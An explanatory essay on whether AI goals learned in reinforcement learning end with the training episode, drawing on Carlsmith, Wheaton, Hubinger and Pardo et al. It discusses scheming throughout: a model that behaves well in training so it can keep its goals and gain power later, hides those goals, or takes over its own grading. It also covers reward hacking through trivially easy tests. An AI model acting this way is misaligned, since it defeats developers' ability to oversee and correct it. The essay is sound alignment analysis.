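# Why episode-bounded goals may be unnatural for objectives about the world

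## Episodes, goals and why their end dates matter

An episode-bounded goal gives no weight to anything that happens after a training episode ends. The episode is, roughly, the stretch of time whose outcomes determine how training adjusts an AI system. AI safety researchers are interested in such goals because a system that doesn't care what happens after the episode has no motive to behave well now in order to gain power later. It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce them. Reward depends only on what happens inside the episode, so a system might learn to ignore what happens afterward. But much of what developers want from these systems is a state of the world, such as working code or a satisfied user, and descriptions of these states rarely include a date when they stop mattering.

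### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it based on the scores. For example, a language model that writes software has parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, that determine how probable each action is in each situation. This mapping from situations to probabilities is the model's policy. The model receives a task, reads and edits files, runs commands, and continues until it hands over a program, which a grader then scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, uses a coding agent like this as an example. The agent's reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that estimates how good the work is.

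The training algorithm next works out how much credit each action should get. In the basic version this is the return, the sum of the rewards from that action onward:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum stops at the last step of the episode. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research's analysis of systems that pursue reward or something close to it, the standard practice with language models is to give one reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return.

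The algorithm compares this return with what the model typically achieves on the task. The difference is the advantage, A_t. Finally it shifts the parameters θ a small distance in the direction

Σ_t A_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in situation s_t. The gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ, points towards parameter values that make the action more probable, so a positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the coding agent attempts a task eight times and passes six tests on average. An attempt that passes nine has an advantage of three, and the update makes every action in that attempt slightly more likely, including those that contributed nothing. Over thousands of tasks the useful actions win out, because they turn up more often in the attempts that score well.

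These formulas don't include later events. A program that passes its tests but corrupts a customer's database a month later produces the same update as one that runs without fault for ten years.

### Two concepts of an episode

Where the sum stops therefore matters a good deal, and the word "episode" does not specify it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, separates two concepts. The incentivized episode is the period that training actively pushes a model to optimise over. Training would not penalise a model for ignoring every consequence after that period. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-looking unit developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one chat with a user.

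The two often coincide. Developers tend to give the reward at the end of each game and then reset the board, so that no move in one game can affect the next. But this depends on the particular set-up, so one has to check how the updates are computed.

The incentivized episode can be longer than what developers call an episode, as in one method for training language agents to play games. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, call each attempt at a game an episode. Their agent gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle and writes a reflection on each failure before it tries again. The algorithm credits an action in the first attempt with the return from that attempt, plus 0.6 times the return from the second and 0.36 times the return from the third. A losing move in Minesweeper that reveals where the mines are can thus earn credit for a win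 two attempts later. The agent therefore has an incentive to look past the current game, and developers would be wrong to assume otherwise because each game is called an episode.

The incentivized episode can also be shorter than what researchers call an episode. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two-step coding problems, in which it first wrote tests and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, because easy tests made the second step's reward easy to get. The MONA method updates each step using only that step's reward and an overseer's advance judgement of how useful the step will be. Easy tests then earned nothing from the program that followed, and the resulting model did better on held-out tests of real quality, although it scored worse on the measured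 reward. The researchers count both steps as one episode, but the incentivized episode is a single step, because the update reflects later events only through the overseer's forecast, which is fixed before they happen.

The mismatch is harder to spot when an algorithm looks short-sighted but does not behave that way. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a simple game in which an agent either cooperates or defects at every step. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The researchers set γ to zero, so that only the present reward should count, and a simple policy-gradient learner learned to defect. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. An agent that mostly repeats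 its last action usually cooperates after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and defects after defecting, when the reward is −½. The estimates reflect this correlation, so cooperation looks about as good as defection. Krueger and colleagues also got cooperation by adding an outer loop of selection, which periodically replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth.

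These are small artificial cases, and the effect in the last one depended on the random seed, but they show that a label is poor evidence about incentives. Carlsmith therefore reserves the word "episode", used on its own, for the incentivized kind. Redwood Research defines an episode slightly differently, as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. A useful consequence is that an episode need not match a transcript. One transcript contains two episodes if developers ask the coding agent to check its own work for mistakes and reward the check separately. If they pool the work from a dozen transcripts into one score, all twelve form a single episode.

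On either definition, training responds directly only to consequences that occur before the end of the episode. The system's goal could still extend past that point. Training might favour a longer-term goal indirectly, for instance because that goal is simpler to represent and does equally well within the episode.

### Four kinds of goal

The update rule determines which behaviour becomes more likely, but not what goal, if any, the model acquires in the process. In particular, that goal need not be reward. Carlsmith treats the claim that models learn to pursue reward as a substantive hypothesis that might be true of some systems and not others.

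Goals can be sorted by what they are about. A world-directed goal is about a state of the world, which for the coding agent could be a program that works. A reward-directed goal is about the score itself, so the agent writes a working program only because, and only when, this brings a high score. If the tests contain an error, the reward-directed agent will satisfy the faulty test, while an agent that cares about the program has a reason not to.

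Goals also differ in how far they reach in time. A system with a within-episode goal is indifferent in practice to whatever happens after the episode. Such a goal need not mention episodes. For example, "the tests pass by step 50" is a within-episode goal if every session runs for at least fifty steps. A beyond-episode goal gives some weight to outcomes after the episode has ended, and may give weight to earlier ones too. The two distinctions combine to give four cases for a coding agent whose episode ends when the grader scores the program.

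| | Within-episode | Beyond-episode |
|---|---|---|
| World-directed | The program works when the agent hands it over for scoring. | The program works for as long as the customer uses it. |
| Reward-directed | This attempt gets a high score. | The total of all scores, from this attempt and every later one, is high. |

The bottom right-hand case is easy to overlook. Carlsmith complains that people move too quickly from the idea that a model wants reward on the episode, which is what training pushes it towards, to the idea that it wants to maximize reward over all time.

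What a system "wants", in the sense that matters here, is whatever goal best explains and predicts its choices. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and quantify it. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Without assuming anything about what goes on inside the mouse, they ask how much better one predicts its moves by supposing that it is after the cheese than by guessing at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), one that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

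A model may have no coherent goal even in this modest sense. Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that the goal-directedness of AI systems will be "messy", made up of local habits and impulses, like a person's desire for a cookie that arises only when they walk past the jar. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise allows for "kludges", collections of narrow motivations that together earn high reward though none would do so alone. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer some experimental support in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divided AI models' errors into a consistent part and a random part, and found that the random share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. That result is only about failures, however, and a system that makes erratic mistakes could still be pursuing something fairly steady when it succeeds. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the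 Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Even if that is right, some descriptions of a system predict its behaviour better than others, and one can still ask whether the better description includes an end date.

Training may give little evidence either way. For example, the coding agent might be able to fix a bug with either a quick patch, which will fail when a date format changes next year, or a sturdier repair. If the repair takes longer and sometimes leaves the program unfinished, an agent with a beyond-episode goal might accept that risk and lose reward, and training would push against the choice. If the two fixes take equally long and pass the same tests, training will never penalise the agent for choosing the sturdier one. In the many sessions where the best program for today is also the best for next year, the two goals lead to the same actions.

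### Why the end date matters

The main reason to worry about goals that outlast the episode is scheming, which means performing well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose a model understands that it is in training and has a goal its developers did not intend. If it pursues that goal openly, it will get a low score, and training may then change the goal, or the developers may decide not to deploy the model. If it behaves as they wish, it may keep the goal and have more freedom to pursue it after the episode ends.

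The investment is worthwhile only if the agent cares about that return. Let C be the loss to the model's goal within the episode from playing along, B the gain to that goal afterwards, and w the weight of the period after the episode in that goal. Playing along to gain power later makes sense only if w·B is greater than C. For a within-episode goal, w is zero, so the later gain counts for nothing however large it is. Scheming therefore requires a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that seeks reward on the episode at a time when no AI system could seize power for at least six months. If its episodes are shorter than that, it has no incentive to help prepare a takeover, and it would even report other systems' plans for one if reporting earned reward in time.

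Some definitions of scheming don't require a beyond-episode goal. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), an experimental paper, describes a schemer as a system that behaves as intended when it believes it is in training or under evaluation, and pursues its own goals when it believes it is not. A system with a within-episode goal could also behave this way if being caught would lower its score before the episode ended. The narrower definition, in which the system behaves well to gain power later, does require a beyond-episode goal.

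A beyond-episode goal is also far from sufficient for scheming. Carlsmith lists two further conditions: the model must understand its situation, and it must conclude that getting reward now is a good way to gain power. He puts the overall chance of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. Many beyond-episode goals look harmless or even desirable. A customer would presumably prefer a coding agent that cared whether the program still worked next year. A within-episode goal doesn't make a system safe, either. A reward-directed system might take control of its own grading if it could do so before the episode ended, and Redwood Research points out that a system that regards its whole deployment as one long episode could have time to do much more.

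Still, a system whose goals had an end date would have no motive to scheme, whatever else it cared about. Developers cannot assume that a system's goals will have one. Some researchers hold that goals have no end date by default, and a model that processes its work as tokens and turns may not know when its episode ends in any case. The coding agent's reward is settled when the grader scores the program, but the program continues to exist, and it is unclear what would make a learned goal stop at that point.

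## The argument that goals have no end date by default

Perhaps nothing would. Carlsmith gives a short argument to that effect, for which he credits discussions with the AI safety researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Evan Hubinger. Goals, he suggests, do not come with time limits by default, and making a model indifferent to everything after a certain moment takes extra work. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

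1. A goal has no time limit unless something gives it one.
2. A time limit is extra structure, and a limit at the end of a training episode is a very particular piece of structure.
3. Ordinary training does not clearly supply it. Developers may not know how to add such a limit, and may not want one if they hope to use the model for long-term work.
4. So the goal that a model learns may reach past the episode.

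The conclusion is modest. Nobody has to suppose that training rewards concern for the distant future, only that training might leave such concern alone.

### The maths problem and the gold coins

Suppose developers train a model on maths problems and allow it five minutes for each. Carlsmith thinks that "solve the math problem I've been given" would be a natural goal for it to learn. That goal need not end when the five minutes do, so if the model runs out of time on a problem, it might still prefer a world in which someone solves it. Carlsmith compares this with people who discount the future because they can't predict or affect it, not because they think it matters less.

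His other example makes it easier to see what training can detect. Developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in each episode. It could learn to want coins on the episode, or it could learn to want coins over all time. Write c_t for the number of coins it collects at step t, and T for the last step of the episode. The two goals are then to maximise

U_episode = Σ_{t≤T} c_t

U_all-time = Σ_{t≤T} c_t + Σ_{t>T} c_t

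Suppose an episode ends at step T. The goal of maximizing coins up to step T and the goal of maximizing coins over all time differ only in the coins that come after T. If nothing the model does during the episode affects those later coins, they add the same constant to every option and don't change which option is best. A model with either goal then takes the same actions and earns the same reward, so the reward gives training no basis for favoring one goal over the other. The same is true if the model's actions do affect later coins but the model doesn't know that later episodes exist.

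As with the coding agent's choice between two repairs, the goals lead to different behavior only when concern for the future reduces reward now. Suppose the model can bury three coins that will turn into ten after the episode ends. A model that wants coins over all time buries them and loses three units of reward, so training makes that choice less likely.

### How a long reach became the default

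In an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) treated far-reaching goals as something that needed a cause, rather than as the default. They were discussing deceptive alignment, the form of scheming in which a model behaves as its training demands to stop training from changing its goal. They wrote that one condition for this is an objective that "extends across parameter updates", so that the model cares what later, updated versions of itself will do.

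The paper illustrates the condition with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B. It runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, an update gives it the goal of reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. A robot that cares about all five runs will therefore pretend to want A. A robot that cares only about the current run has no reason to pretend, so it heads for B and training corrects it.

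The example stipulates a goal that spans all five runs. Hubinger and colleagues said it was unclear when training would encourage such goals in practice. They thought the most plausible case was a set-up that required them, such as one where an agent's actions have permanent consequences across episodes. On Carlsmith's definition, such an environment may just have longer episodes than its designers realised.

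Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue instead from how models generalise. They focus on "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long timeframes, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. They expect models to acquire these mostly by extending what they have learned to situations unlike their training. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. It seems to have learned something like general obedience. A more advanced model might likewise follow instructions over much longer periods than it met in training. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

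That comparison likens a time limit to a restriction to one language. The French example does show that a model can drop a restriction that its training never tested, but it is weaker evidence about time. Ngo and colleagues also cite networks that solve longer versions of a problem than any they trained on. Those networks have extended their competence to longer tasks, but a model that does this may still have no goals for what happens after the longer task ends.

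*Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects reasons why a model might care about later episodes, illustrates the simplicity argument with an imaginary AI that collects stamps. Its developers reward it each day for that day's stamps. The goal "maximize stamps indefinitely" is shorter to state than "maximize stamps up until 11:59 pm today", though a goal that is shorter in English may not be easier for a network to learn. A comment below the essay suggests that many people in machine learning start from the opposite default, and ask why a model would care about what happens after the episode if it earns nothing for it.

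### Goals that end without a deadline

The claim that goals have no time limit by default is most convincing as a claim about how goals are worded. "Solve the problem", for example, contains no date. But a goal that doesn't mention next year might leave that period unspecified, which is different from applying to all of time. We can't conclude anything about a model's behaviour without knowing how it treats what the goal leaves unspecified.

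Carlsmith himself describes a goal that stops at the episode's end even though it includes no deadline. A model might care that its answer to a user is honest but not care about the answer's consequences at all, including those after the episode. By contrast, a model that wants the user to hold true beliefs has something to care about long after the conversation ends, because the user could forget the answer tomorrow or hear a lie next week.

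The difference lies in what the goal is about. For the coding agent, "this code follows the style guide" is true or false once the agent has written the code, whereas "this program works" can become false next year. The default argument therefore has much more force for goals about states of the world than for goals about the model's own conduct. (A wish to solve the maths problem oneself, as opposed to a wish for someone to solve it, sits somewhere in between.)

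This would seriously restrict the argument if developers mostly trained models to behave in certain ways and cared little about outcomes, but Carlsmith doubts that they do. When a company trains a model to be harmless, it wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if it won't go off for ten years. A flat rule against giving bomb-making instructions would handle that case without any concern for the future. But people also want AI systems to avoid harms that no rule lists, such as a project that will poison the drinking water in a century, and it is hard to see how a model could do that without giving some weight to distant consequences.

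Even if a model's goal has a time limit, that limit may not match the end of the episode. Carlsmith points out that a model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps, while the episode, as he defines it, covers a stretch of calendar time. He takes this as a further reason to expect goals to extend beyond the episode.

### What training penalises

Carlsmith raises two considerations against the default argument. Training updates never directly push a model to care about what happens after the episode, and they push against such concern whenever it leads the model to sacrifice reward. He imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on an impassioned letter urging people to solve the problem sometime in the next century. Suppose the model has a one-in-ten chance of solving the problem itself and thinks a letter gives a one-in-five chance that somebody eventually will. If its goal has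 no end date, the model will prefer to write the letter. The letter earns no reward, so training makes such letters less likely.

It is less clear what the model learns from being penalised for writing letters. An end date on its goal would stop it from writing them, but so would a lower opinion of what letters achieve, a preference for solving problems itself, or a habit of getting on with the task. Only the end date limits how far into the future the goal extends, so a single kind of penalty can stop the behaviour without changing that. Developers could make the other changes harder to sustain by offering the model many different trades between present and future and penalising the wrong choice each time.

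Concern for the future can also reduce reward in less obvious ways. A model that puts some of its effort into consequences that training never measures has less left for the ones it does measure, and Carlsmith thinks this will often keep it from getting the maximum reward. How much that matters depends on what he calls slack, the room that training leaves for models that do less than their best. A far-reaching goal could survive if there is a lot of slack, but if there is little, even a small distraction would count against the goal over thousands of tasks.

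So the absence of direct pressure gives each side only limited support. If training doesn't penalise concern for next year, whether a model develops it depends on how networks generalise and on what the model had learned beforehand. Carlsmith takes the possibility that a model will develop such concern seriously but doesn't find it especially likely. Many accounts of scheming begin with a model acquiring a drive such as curiosity or a desire for power because it is useful in many episodes. He objects that this usefulness gives no incentive to pursue curiosity or power beyond the episode, and he calls the assumption of a suitably ambitious long-term goal "one of the weaker parts of the classic story".

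### Wheaton's objection

David Wheaton goes further in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), an essay written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% for the first AI powerful enough to transform society. He assumes that developers will first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then use human feedback to teach it to follow directions within ethical limits. To become deceptive, this model would need to have long-term goals and understand both what its training is for and its own situation. Wheaton thinks the model would develop long-term goals late, if at all.

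Wheaton's reasoning starts from the small size of each update in gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's parameters. Each update responds only to performance on the current batch of examples. An update that slightly lengthened the model's horizon would not improve that performance, and it would give the model a competing priority, which should reduce its reward. Each step therefore pushes towards a shorter horizon. Rewarding the model for events in a later episode would only make the episode longer, and Wheaton doubts that the model would generalise any further. Developers would probably need decades' worth of training data to produce a goal that spans decades.

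He argues that pre-training will already have given the model good concepts of following directions and of ethical constraint, and that feedback can attach the model's goals to those concepts early on. On his account, the model will have the right goals by the time it plans far ahead, so it will have no reason to hide them.

Much of this is hard to dispute, but Wheaton writes as though the goal starts with a short horizon and something must extend it. On the default argument, a goal like "solve the problem" never had a short horizon. In sessions where working hard on the problem is the best plan for both today and the next century, a model with an unlimited goal earns full reward without any help from the training updates. The disagreement is then about how often concern for the future hurts performance during training, and by how much. Wheaton expects a steady loss, since the longer-term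 aim competes for the model's effort. Neither he nor Carlsmith has measured it.

His point about small updates has more force against another route to long-term goals that Carlsmith discusses. A model that understands its training might have a short-term curiosity that distracts it from its work. If it cared about satisfying that curiosity over the long run, it might behave perfectly for now to protect the goal, and its reward would rise. Training might then favour the longer horizon because it leads to scheming. But a slightly longer horizon need not lead to any scheming, especially if the model still can't escape further training in that time. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It seems doubtful that any tiny change to his synapses would make him devote himself to the far future instead. Carlsmith doesn't rule the route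 out, because people have had similar doubts about the evolution of the eye, and a network with billions of parameters may offer gradual paths that nobody would think of.

The claim that training must last as long as the goal is easier to resist. A company that wants an AI to maximise its profits over the next year can't wait a year to score each attempt, but it can have an evaluator judge after a few minutes whether the AI's actions look likely to be profitable. *Non-myopia stories* gives a similar case, in which a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. A model that learned to forecast user growth and aim for it would score well, although every episode ends before any users arrive. Carlsmith acknowledges that such training might instead teach the model to impress the evaluator. He adds that an evaluator's guesses may not distinguish a profitable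 plan from one that is profitable but also seriously harms outsiders, so the model could learn the wrong long-term goal. Still, these cases show that a short episode can encourage a long-term aim. Wheaton himself expects developers to train for long-term goals deliberately, though he thinks they will begin with short-term ones.

Pre-training may also be less short-sighted than he supposes. He stresses that a model predicts each piece of text separately, with no incentive to do worse on one word for the sake of a later one. Carlsmith notes that in the standard design for language models, training still encourages the network to prepare for later words while it processes the current one, though this foresight covers a few pages at most. The text itself is a more direct source of long horizons, because people with long-term plans wrote it. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of asking a language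 model how Elon Musk would run a business. A model that can answer well must be able to reproduce a person's long-term planning, and it might carry some of that over into its own conduct, although a model can imitate someone's ambitions without having them.

Humans are the usual example of a mismatch between the process that shapes a mind and what the mind ends up caring about. Natural selection worked through survival and reproduction, yet some people now worry about the world a million years from now. The comparison is weaker than it first appears because the effects of genes carry on indefinitely, evolution searches far more randomly than gradient descent, and culture has also shaped human values. It shows that a process without foresight can produce minds with very distant concerns, but not that it normally does.

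Wheaton's conclusion also leaves open whether learned goals have end dates. If feedback attaches a model's goals to following directions and behaving ethically, that makes the goals good without limiting how long they last. A model that cares about what its user wanted could still care about it next year. Deceptive alignment requires a goal that is both far-reaching and wrong, so Wheaton could be right that it is very unlikely even if most learned goals have no end date.

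### From habits to a long-term goal

Wheaton and his critics tend to write as if a model has one well-defined goal with a definite time horizon. Carlsmith, who thinks messier motives are quite likely, describes another way a model could end up with a long horizon. Training on gold coins might at first produce only a loose mix of habits and impulses that favour coins, which is enough for the model to do well for most of training. Later the model might reflect on these tendencies, try to make them coherent, and conclude that what it "really wants" is as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith reads the AI safety writers Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky as assuming a step like this.

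On this account, the model's own reasoning extends the goal's time horizon, so no training update has to, and Wheaton's point about small updates is much weaker. A conclusion from one session would still need some way to last, such as further training that reinforces it. If the model reflects after it has understood how its training works, it may be able to hide the resulting goal, and penalties for long-term behaviour would come too late.

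Humans are a rough precedent. Evolution gave them a mix of desires, and some of them, after thinking about ethics, decided they should try to benefit the very distant future. Ngo and colleagues give a similar example that involves less philosophy. Humans evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and many now seek it from strangers across the world or from later generations.

Carlsmith is sceptical of using this precedent to predict what AI systems will do. Plenty of people manage difficult intellectual work without ever organising their desires in this way, and a capable AI may not need to either. If it does reflect, the outcome will depend on what it starts with, and habits that mostly concern the current episode could settle into a goal limited to that episode. Thoughtful people often decide to focus on the near term. He also worries that the many people in AI alignment who are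 longtermists, meaning they give great moral weight to the far future, may be too quick to assume that any rational mind would end up agreeing with them.

He finds the route more plausible when developers train the model on ambitious, long-running tasks. Their feedback might convey the target only vaguely, and the model might settle on a long-term goal that nobody intended as it works out its goals. But much of the long horizon would then come from the developers' own target.

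## How a deadline enters what an agent learns

The default argument assumes that a goal has no time limit unless something gives it one. In reinforcement learning, an obvious candidate is the clock that stops each attempt after a fixed number of steps. Developers often add it for convenience, so that a robot starts from many different positions and doesn't spend its whole training in one corner. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) found in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the same cut-off can lead an agent to disregard everything after it, or to behave as if the episode would continue. The outcome depends on what the agent can observe and on how the learning update treats the final step.

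### The value of a state with time left

For an agent that will run indefinitely, the discounted return has no last term. Let r_{t+1} be the reward that follows the action at step t, with t starting at 0. The sum is then

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + …

Here γ has to be below 1, or the sum could grow without bound. If every attempt stops after T steps, the sum has a last term:

G_{t:T} = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + … + γ^{T−t−1}·r_T

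This sum is finite even if γ equals 1, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to look beyond step T.

Many algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state. For the endless sum the state alone is enough, because a robot standing upright has the same prospects at step 10 as at step 900. For the limited sum it is not. If the robot earns one point for every step it stays up and γ is 1, standing upright is worth 990 points with 990 steps left and one point with one step left. So the value must also depend on the time remaining:

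v(s, T − t) = E[G_{t:T} | s_t = s]

One can work these values out backwards from the end. With no steps left, every state is worth nothing. With k steps left, a state is worth the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state with k − 1 steps left:

v(s, k) = E[r + γ·v(s′, k − 1)], with v(s, 0) = 0

*Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds learning algorithms on this recursion, with a separate value function for each number of steps ahead. Pardo and colleagues describe the same structure as a stack of T copies of the environment, in which every action moves the agent down one copy. The same posture in two copies therefore counts as two different states, and the best action may differ between them.

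### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues' smallest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it cannot leave and gets a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump just before the time limit.

If T = 5, an agent that jumps at once earns 1 and then loses 1 on each of the four remaining steps, for a total of 1 − 4 = −3. An agent that stays throughout earns 0. An agent that stays for four steps and then jumps earns 1, because the episode ends before any losses begin.

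| Steps left | Total from jumping now | Total from waiting until the last step to jump |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that can't see how many steps remain cannot learn to wait and then jump, because every moment in A looks the same to it and it has to respond the same way each time. If it tries jumping equally often at each of the five steps, its jumps earn −1 on average, so it learns not to jump. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If it jumps with a small probability p at each step, the five outcomes are about equally likely and add up to −5, so it expects to lose about 5p. Larger probabilities also lose, so the best it can do is stay in A forever.

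To such an agent, the end of the episode looks like a chance event whose apparent odds depend on the agent's own behaviour. An agent that never leaves its starting state sees the episode end there once every T steps, while one that always leaves immediately never sees it end there. Pardo and colleagues note that if T never varies, an agent that can count the steps so far has all the information it needs without a countdown.

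### Agents that can see the clock

Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots on 19 standard control tasks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. They gave half of the agents one extra input, the time remaining in the episode (scaled to run from −1 to 1), and called these agents time-aware. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps on most tasks.

The time-aware agents learned more reliably, and on several tasks they did much better. With γ at 0.99, the ordinary agents often kept pace at first and then levelled off. Early in training, a robot falls long before the time limit, so the limit hardly matters. As the robot improves, it reaches the limit more often, and the same posture is sometimes followed by hundreds of points and sometimes by almost none, depending on the time left. This inconsistency is worse with γ at 1, and the ordinary agents' performance often collapsed.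 On a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent learned that the reward it could still expect fell steadily as time ran out, while the ordinary agent slowly settled on one average estimate for every moment.

A time-aware agent can also adjust how much risk it takes. In one task the researchers designed, a car is stuck behind slow traffic, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit. The time-aware agent varied how often it overtook according to both the distance and the time left. Agents that did not observe the time left learned a fixed mix of the two actions for each position, and that mix differed between training runs.

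The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the time-aware Hopper learned to hop efficiently and then dive forward just before the end. The dive gains some distance, and the fall it guarantees happens after the last reward. The Hopper without a clock never learned to dive, and with γ at 1 it sometimes learned to stand still and collect a small bonus for not falling over.

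The dive is what one would expect from a system with a within-episode goal, since the Hopper gives up all its future hopping for a slightly better result by step 300. The limit came from a reward sum that stopped at step 300 and an input that showed step 300 approaching, without any explicit instruction to disregard what happens later. The effect is easy to see here because the Hopper can do better before step 300 by doing worse afterward, whereas the coding agent was choosing between two equally quick bug fixes. It may be wrong to call this a goal, because a small network that had simply learned to lunge when one input gets low would look the same on video.

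Agents often do well enough without knowing the time. Pardo and colleagues suggest that some never reach the time limit, and some discount the future so heavily that not knowing the time does little harm. Others can estimate the time from what they observe. For example, if a robot runs forward at a steady speed, the distance it has covered is a fair guide to how much time has passed.

### Learning past the cut-off

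Sometimes the time limit is no part of the task. Developers may want a robot that walks for as long as its battery lasts, and use short episodes only because these expose it to a wider variety of situations. Pardo and colleagues say it is a common mistake to treat the clock in such cases like a fall, as an event after which there is nothing more to earn. Their alternative is partial-episode bootstrapping. "Bootstrapping" here means using one estimate to improve another, and the method works like this:

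1. The agent acts until the clock stops it at step T, in some state s_T.
2. The algorithm looks up its current estimate of v(s_T), the reward that usually follows such a state. It can estimate this because in other episodes the agent passed through similar states with time to spare.
3. It adds this estimate, suitably discounted, to the rewards the agent actually collected, giving G_{t:T} + γ^{T−t}·v(s_T).
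4. It updates the agent as though it had observed the whole sum. If the episode ended because the robot fell, it adds nothing.

With γ at 0.99, the earlier robot that earns one point for each step it stays upright would have a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if it ran forever without falling. An update that treats the time limit as a real ending would value the last step before the limit at 1. Bootstrapping values that step at 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as every other step, so the time limit no longer affects the objective.

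The Hopper also no longer has a reason to dive. If it is mid-dive when the episode reaches its time limit, it is in a state that usually leads to a fall, so the estimate added in step 3 is low. Training now penalises the dive, even though no episode runs long enough to show that particular fall.

One Hopper trained in this way on episodes of only 200 steps later hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Pardo and colleagues also ran a systematic comparison, training Hoppers and two-legged walkers on 300-step episodes and testing them for up to a million steps. The agents with bootstrapping did far better than ordinary agents. The pattern was the same in a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, but in 1,000-step tests the agents with bootstrapping reached many more targets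 than the ordinary ones.

The million steps are weaker evidence of long-term concern than they seem. A Hopper that reacts to its current posture well enough to stay upright for the next few seconds will stay upright indefinitely. At step 10, it doesn't have to give any weight to step 900,000. With γ at 0.99 it hardly could, because a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The experiment does show that the objective extended past the cut-off. A forecast stands in for the part that nobody observes, as it does for the evaluator in Carlsmith's profit example.

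### One cut-off, three policies

Pardo and colleagues compared the different treatments in a small gridworld. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom left corner. Each move gives -1, and staying put gives 0. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches either of those corners. The environment, rewards and time limit were the same for all three agents.

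| Sees the steps left | What the update adds at the cut-off | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | Goes to the nearer prize if there is time, otherwise stays put |
| No | Nothing | Heads for the nearer prize whether or not there is time |
| No | The estimated value of the last cell | Heads for the larger prize, however far away |

The first agent has a limited objective, the third has an unlimited one, and the second has something that fits neither description. The second agent's error comes from averaging. A cell next to the larger prize is worth 49. In cells further out, the time limit ends the episode after about a third of the agent's moves, and the agent then learns only that moving loses a point. After the other two thirds, it also adds in the value of the next cell. By the researchers' formula, this makes a cell two moves from the prize worth about 31, one three moves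 away about 20 and one four moves away about 12. An agent four moves away can't arrive in three steps and will only lose points by trying, but it sets off because 12 is more than zero.

When training episodes have a cut-off, an agent needs a clock to learn an objective with that deadline. To learn an objective without a deadline, it needs a correction to its updates, because hiding the clock isn't enough. In a gridworld with two prizes, an agent without the clock or the correction doesn't learn either objective. This complicates the premise that a time limit is extra structure and that objectives lack one by default, though such a small example can't refute an argument about goals in general.

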